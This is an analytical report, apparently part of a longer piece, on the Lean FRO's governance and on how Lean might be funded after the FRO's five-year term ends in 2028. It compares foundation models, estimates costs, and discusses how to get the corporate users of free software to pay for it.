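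When one user asked where to suggest improvements to proof automation, Kyle Miller of the FRO told him that the team pays attention to Zulip. The process is therefore informal. Users comment after the FRO has written its roadmap, and the FRO doesn't have to explain why it rejects an idea.

Users who give no money have also changed the FRO's priorities. During the first year, Mathlib suffered from repeated regressions (updates that made something worse) and a backlog of technical debt. In response, the FRO redesigned parts of Lean, hired more experts, and promised to invest more in Mathlib in year two. Mathlib's contributors have some bargaining power because a Lean release that breaks the largest Lean library is a very public failure.

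### Who controls Mathlib

Unlike Lean's users, Mathlib's contributors have a formal vote. Every year, the members of all the project's teams elect an admin team to oversee the library. Each member has an equal vote, but users who don't belong to a team can't vote. According to the Lean community's *Admin team* page, the admin team's duties are mostly procedural. It works out how the project should make a decision and finds ways to resolve conflicts.

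Four of the admin team's nine members have FRO roles: de Moura, Ullrich, Johan Commelin and Kim Morrison. A fifth, Avigad, was an FRO director on the 2024 list. The other four work at Carnegie Mellon, Brown University, Paris-Saclay University and Google DeepMind.

This overlap makes Mathlib a weaker check on the FRO than its separate funding would suggest. If the FRO wanted to change Lean in a way that broke much of Mathlib, five of the nine people responsible for settling the dispute would have ties to both sides. The overlap is not surprising, since the FRO recruits many of its staff from the Lean community, and voters can replace the admin team each year.

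## What happens to Lean when the five years end?

Under the published plan, the Lean FRO will disband after five years and a permanent nonprofit foundation will take over Lean. The most recent public statement of that plan dates from June 2026. With an estimated 20 months left, neither the Lean FRO nor Convergent Research appears to have announced a foundation, a longer term or any other successor. Keeping the current team would cost roughly $7 million a year, and nobody has said publicly who would pay.

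### What became of the plan

In 2023 the Sloan Foundation expected a nonprofit Lean Foundation to take over once the FRO disbanded. It said this route had worked for other big open-source projects it had supported, but did not name them.

The Lean FRO adopted the same plan in its first roadmap. It wanted to develop "strategies for long-term funding" and then move to a foundation like those for the Rust programming language and the Linux operating system. Its second roadmap, for August 2024 to July 2025, repeated this almost word for word. Neither roadmap gave a budget for the foundation or a date for setting it up. In its review of the first year, the Lean FRO said it had raised enough to put Lean on "a strong path towards self-sufficiency", without explaining what self-sufficiency would mean. A foundation funded by company dues would count, and continued support from a group of donors might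 too.

In its year-three roadmap, the Lean FRO replaced its general mission with seven technical objectives and no longer mentioned the foundation or self-sustainability. The current roadmap, which covers September 2026 to February 2027, doesn't mention either one. The Lean FRO now plans six months at a time because its field is "changing too quickly" for yearly commitments.

These omissions are weak evidence that the plan has changed, because both documents are engineering plans. In June 2026, ten months after the year-three roadmap, the Simons Foundation wrote in an article quoting both founders that the FRO would disband and become a foundation. So the founders had probably not dropped the idea in 2025, and they may well still plan to do this, though Amazon's gift a month after the article could have changed their thinking.

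In January 2026 the Lean FRO's website still described a "5-year mission", and Convergent Research still did in April. By September the Lean FRO had an *About* page that kept the goal of self-sustainability but didn't mention the five years. This could be a routine edit, or the team may want the freedom to run for longer.

The software may not be ready to hand over on time. In January 2026, de Moura promised that 2026 would be the last year of significant changes to the language and its standard library. That would help a successor, because a stable language needs fewer people to maintain it. But the FRO had planned to have a stable standard library by July 2026, and it now aims to get the basic modules "close to stabilization". It also plans deep changes to the compiler, which it will start implementing only in early 2027. If that work takes more than about 18 months, a new foundation will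 inherit it unfinished.

### How other foundations work

The Linux and Rust Foundations get most of their money from companies, many of which pay yearly dues based on their membership level. Those that pay the most get board seats. The Rust Foundation's board also includes directors from the Rust Project, whose developers make decisions about the language. Sponsors therefore help oversee the foundation's budget but don't decide how Rust works.

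Neither foundation employs most of the people who write its software. Many Linux developers, for example, work for companies such as Intel and Red Hat, which need Linux to run well on their products. The Lean FRO, by contrast, employs most of Lean's core developers. A Lean Foundation would therefore have to raise enough money to pay these developers, or companies would have to hire them and let them work on the shared code. De Moura's job at Amazon Web Services (AWS) is already a partial example of the second arrangement.

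The two models are also trade associations for tax purposes, while Convergent is a charity. Private foundations can give to a charity with much less paperwork, so a Lean Foundation that hoped to keep donors like Sloan would probably do better as a charity.

Lean could set up a foundation hosted by an existing organization. *The React Foundation* (Carroll, 2026) describes how React, a popular tool for building user interfaces, passed from Meta to an independent foundation hosted by the Linux Foundation. React's team announced the plan in October 2025 and launched the foundation about four months later, in February 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) said the new body would provide "long-term open governance and operational support". Lean has enough time to do something similar, but it lacks React's list of sponsors. React's foundation started with eight top-level members, including Amazon, Microsoft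 and Huawei.

Haskell is a closer match for Lean, because it is also a functional programming language with deep academic roots and a modest number of industrial users. The Haskell Foundation's *Who We Are* page lists 12 corporate sponsors in three tiers, including Google and the bank Standard Chartered. The foundation's 13 board members include company founders, compiler developers and an accountant who programs as a hobby. The foundation seems to have been short of money or staff. The Haskell Foundation (2026) announced that its executive director would leave in June and credited his "personal sacrifices" with helping it survive "some tough times", but said it was now in good shape. In a follow-up, it explained that board members would share his duties with a new part-time employee.

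A Lean Foundation with Haskell's resources could probably run meetings and maintain a website, but it could not pay 20 engineers. Lean has an advantage over Haskell, though, because AI companies have started to depend on it.

### What other FROs have done

Other FROs offer little precedent because the oldest are only now reaching the end of a five-year term. E11 Bio launched in 2022, according to its *Focused Research Organization* page, so its five years would end around 2027.

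Cultivarium, which started at about the same time, has found one possible next step. Watertown Bio's *Cultivarium Selected for UK Frontier Research Contractor Program* reports that it won a place in the first group of a programme that Renaissance Philanthropy developed with ARIA, a British government research agency. The programme's name suggests that Cultivarium will do research under contract, which could give it an income after its founding grants run out, but this does not show that it is already self-supporting.

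Convergent Research lets an FRO end by licensing its technology to companies, passing its work to a larger academic or government project, or spinning out a company or nonprofit that provides "ongoing services to the research community". In each case, academics and nonprofits keep free use of the results for research. Licensing would make little sense for Lean because its code is already open to everyone, so a nonprofit spin-out is the natural choice.

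### What Lean would need each year

*Report from the FRO* (Breitner, 2025) lists 22 team members. The earlier estimate of about $7 million a year is based on that list, excluding de Moura. Johan Commelin also helps lead the separate Mathlib Initiative, and excluding him too lowers the estimate to about $6.7 million for 20 people. Both estimates assume that the whole team works full time.

Convergent's tax data offer a rough check, although they don't separate out the Lean FRO's spending. Intellispect lists 146 employees and $30.2 million of spending for Convergent in 2023, or about $207,000 per employee. At that rate, 20 people would cost only $4.1 million. The rate is too high for a software team because it includes laboratory space and equipment that Lean doesn't need. But Convergent was growing fast, so the employee count probably includes people who worked there for only part of the year,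 which would make the rate too low. Salaries also vary by country, and the Lean FRO recruits worldwide.

At the earlier upper estimate of $417,000 per person, 21 people would cost almost $9 million, so the plausible range is about $4 million to $9 million a year.

At $7 million a year, the FRO needs almost $12 million to reach the summer of 2028. The four gifts with published amounts total only slightly more, and the FRO must already have spent much of that. So the undisclosed money from Amazon and XTX Markets may have to cover much of the remaining term before any is left for a successor. If Alex Gerko's three-year programme began when he announced it, it is also due to end in about mid-2028, and its five engineers could lose their funding just as the FRO closes.

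A foundation could start smaller, with eight engineers at a cost of about $2.7 million a year. That might be enough to maintain the kernel and compiler and publish regular releases, but most of the new tools, including the FRO's three AI projects, would have to wait or find their own sponsors. One of those projects, Palomar, is a public registry of results that Lean has verified, and it is useful only if somebody keeps it running.

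### Where the money could come from

This table shows estimates of what each source would have to provide if it paid the whole bill alone. The eight-person team is only an example.

| Source | Current team ($7 million a year) | Team of eight ($2.7 million a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight companies paying equal dues | $875,000 each per year | About $330,000 each per year |
| Yearly gifts the size of Harmonic's | 23 | 9 |
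| A second five-year term paid for by philanthropists | $35 million | About $13 million |
| An endowment that pays out 4% a year | $175 million | About $67 million |
| Paid services | 8.5 times what all of Convergent earned from services in 2024 | About 3 times |

Company membership is closest to the published plan. Amazon or Microsoft could easily afford $875,000 a year, but few start-ups could, so a Lean Foundation would have to charge large companies more, as other foundations do. It would then depend on a handful of large members, and losing one could mean laying off several engineers.

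Philanthropists are the most likely source of bridge funding. Gerko and his firm have supported the Lean FRO in two separate years, and the Simons Foundation still takes a close interest in Lean. In the Simons article, de Moura said without philanthropic money Lean "would be impossible to run". A second term would avoid a sudden loss of staff but only postpone the question of who pays for maintenance. It would also be awkward for an organization whose mission was to make Lean self-sustaining.

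An endowment would solve the problem permanently, but the $175 million required is almost as much as Convergent raised for all its FROs in three years. A smaller endowment could still fund the most important work. One of $20 million, the size of Charles Hoskinson's gift to Carnegie Mellon, would pay out $800,000 a year, enough for two engineers to maintain the kernel.

Governments already fund some work related to Lean. In his slides, de Moura mentions a new institute at Carnegie Mellon supported by the US National Science Foundation. But public research grants usually pay for new results, and routine maintenance of Lean produces few. Governments are therefore more likely to fund Lean's users or particular features than the whole payroll.

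Paid services look like a weak source of income so far. According to ProPublica, Convergent earned $819,397 from services across all its FROs in 2024, or 1.1% of its revenue. The Lean FRO's current roadmap mentions "customers", who asked for better tools for AI agents, and turning one such tool, lean-beam, into "a product". Here "customers" probably just means users with commercial needs, because the FRO plans to distribute lean-beam with Lean, which is free. A successor could sell training or support contracts, but it might then compete with start-ups that offer verification services, including some it would want as members.

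The most realistic outcome is that a few large companies pay most of the costs and philanthropists fund work that benefits mathematicians and teachers. This still depends on persuading companies to pay for software they can use for free.

### The free-rider problem

Suppose an improvement to Lean costs $1 million and would save each of ten companies $300,000. Together they would save $3 million, so the improvement is worth making. But no company would pay for it alone, and each would do best if the other nine paid. If all ten wait for the others to pay, nobody makes the improvement, which economists call the free-rider problem.

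Lean's list of users suggests that the problem is real. De Moura's January 2026 slides name eleven companies or company labs that use Lean: AWS, Google DeepMind, Meta's FAIR lab, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Harmonic, Axiom Math, Math Inc., Logical Intelligence and Axiomatic AI. Only Amazon and Harmonic have publicly announced gifts to the Lean FRO. Others may have given privately, and some help in ways that improve Lean but don't pay its maintainers. Google DeepMind supports CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, and a hackathon at Google in December 2025 started work on SymM, a framework that the FRO now develops.

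Rival companies sometimes share the cost of free software. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Invest $12.5 Million in Open Source Security* reported that Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to a joint fund managed by the Linux Foundation's security programmes. An equal $12.5 million would pay for Lean's current team for about 21 months. AWS said that "no single company can solve this problem", because AI is finding security flaws faster than volunteers can fix them.

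Raising money for security is easier than raising it for Lean, because a flaw in a widely used program can expose every company that runs it, while a slow or awkward version of Lean is only annoying. But companies have more reason to fund Lean as they come to rely on it to check code and mathematics written by AI, because a flaw in Lean's kernel could then affect all of them.

Membership dues work partly because members get something that free riders don't, such as a board seat or public credit. A Lean Foundation could offer these without restricting the software, but it would have to be careful with board seats because mathematicians who can't pay dues would also want a say. Rust's division between sponsors and project directors is a useful model.

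Amazon's gift affects whether the other companies decide to pay. In the example above, a company that expected to save $1.5 million would pay the whole $1 million, even though the other nine would benefit for free. Amazon may be in that position, since it uses Lean in so many of its systems. Its support makes work on Lean less likely to stop in 2028.

Amazon's support may make some companies feel safer joining the project, but others may decide not to contribute because Amazon will pay anyway. A matching offer, in which Amazon paid more as others joined, would give these companies a reason to contribute now, but Amazon has not announced one.

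Computer Weekly quoted Amazon executives as promising "long-term" support, but they did not say whether the money would continue after the FRO's term or pass to a successor. If Amazon has committed $2 million a year beyond 2028, a Lean Foundation could start with most of the cost of a small team covered. If the money ends with the FRO, the founders have until the summer of 2028 to find the whole amount elsewhere.
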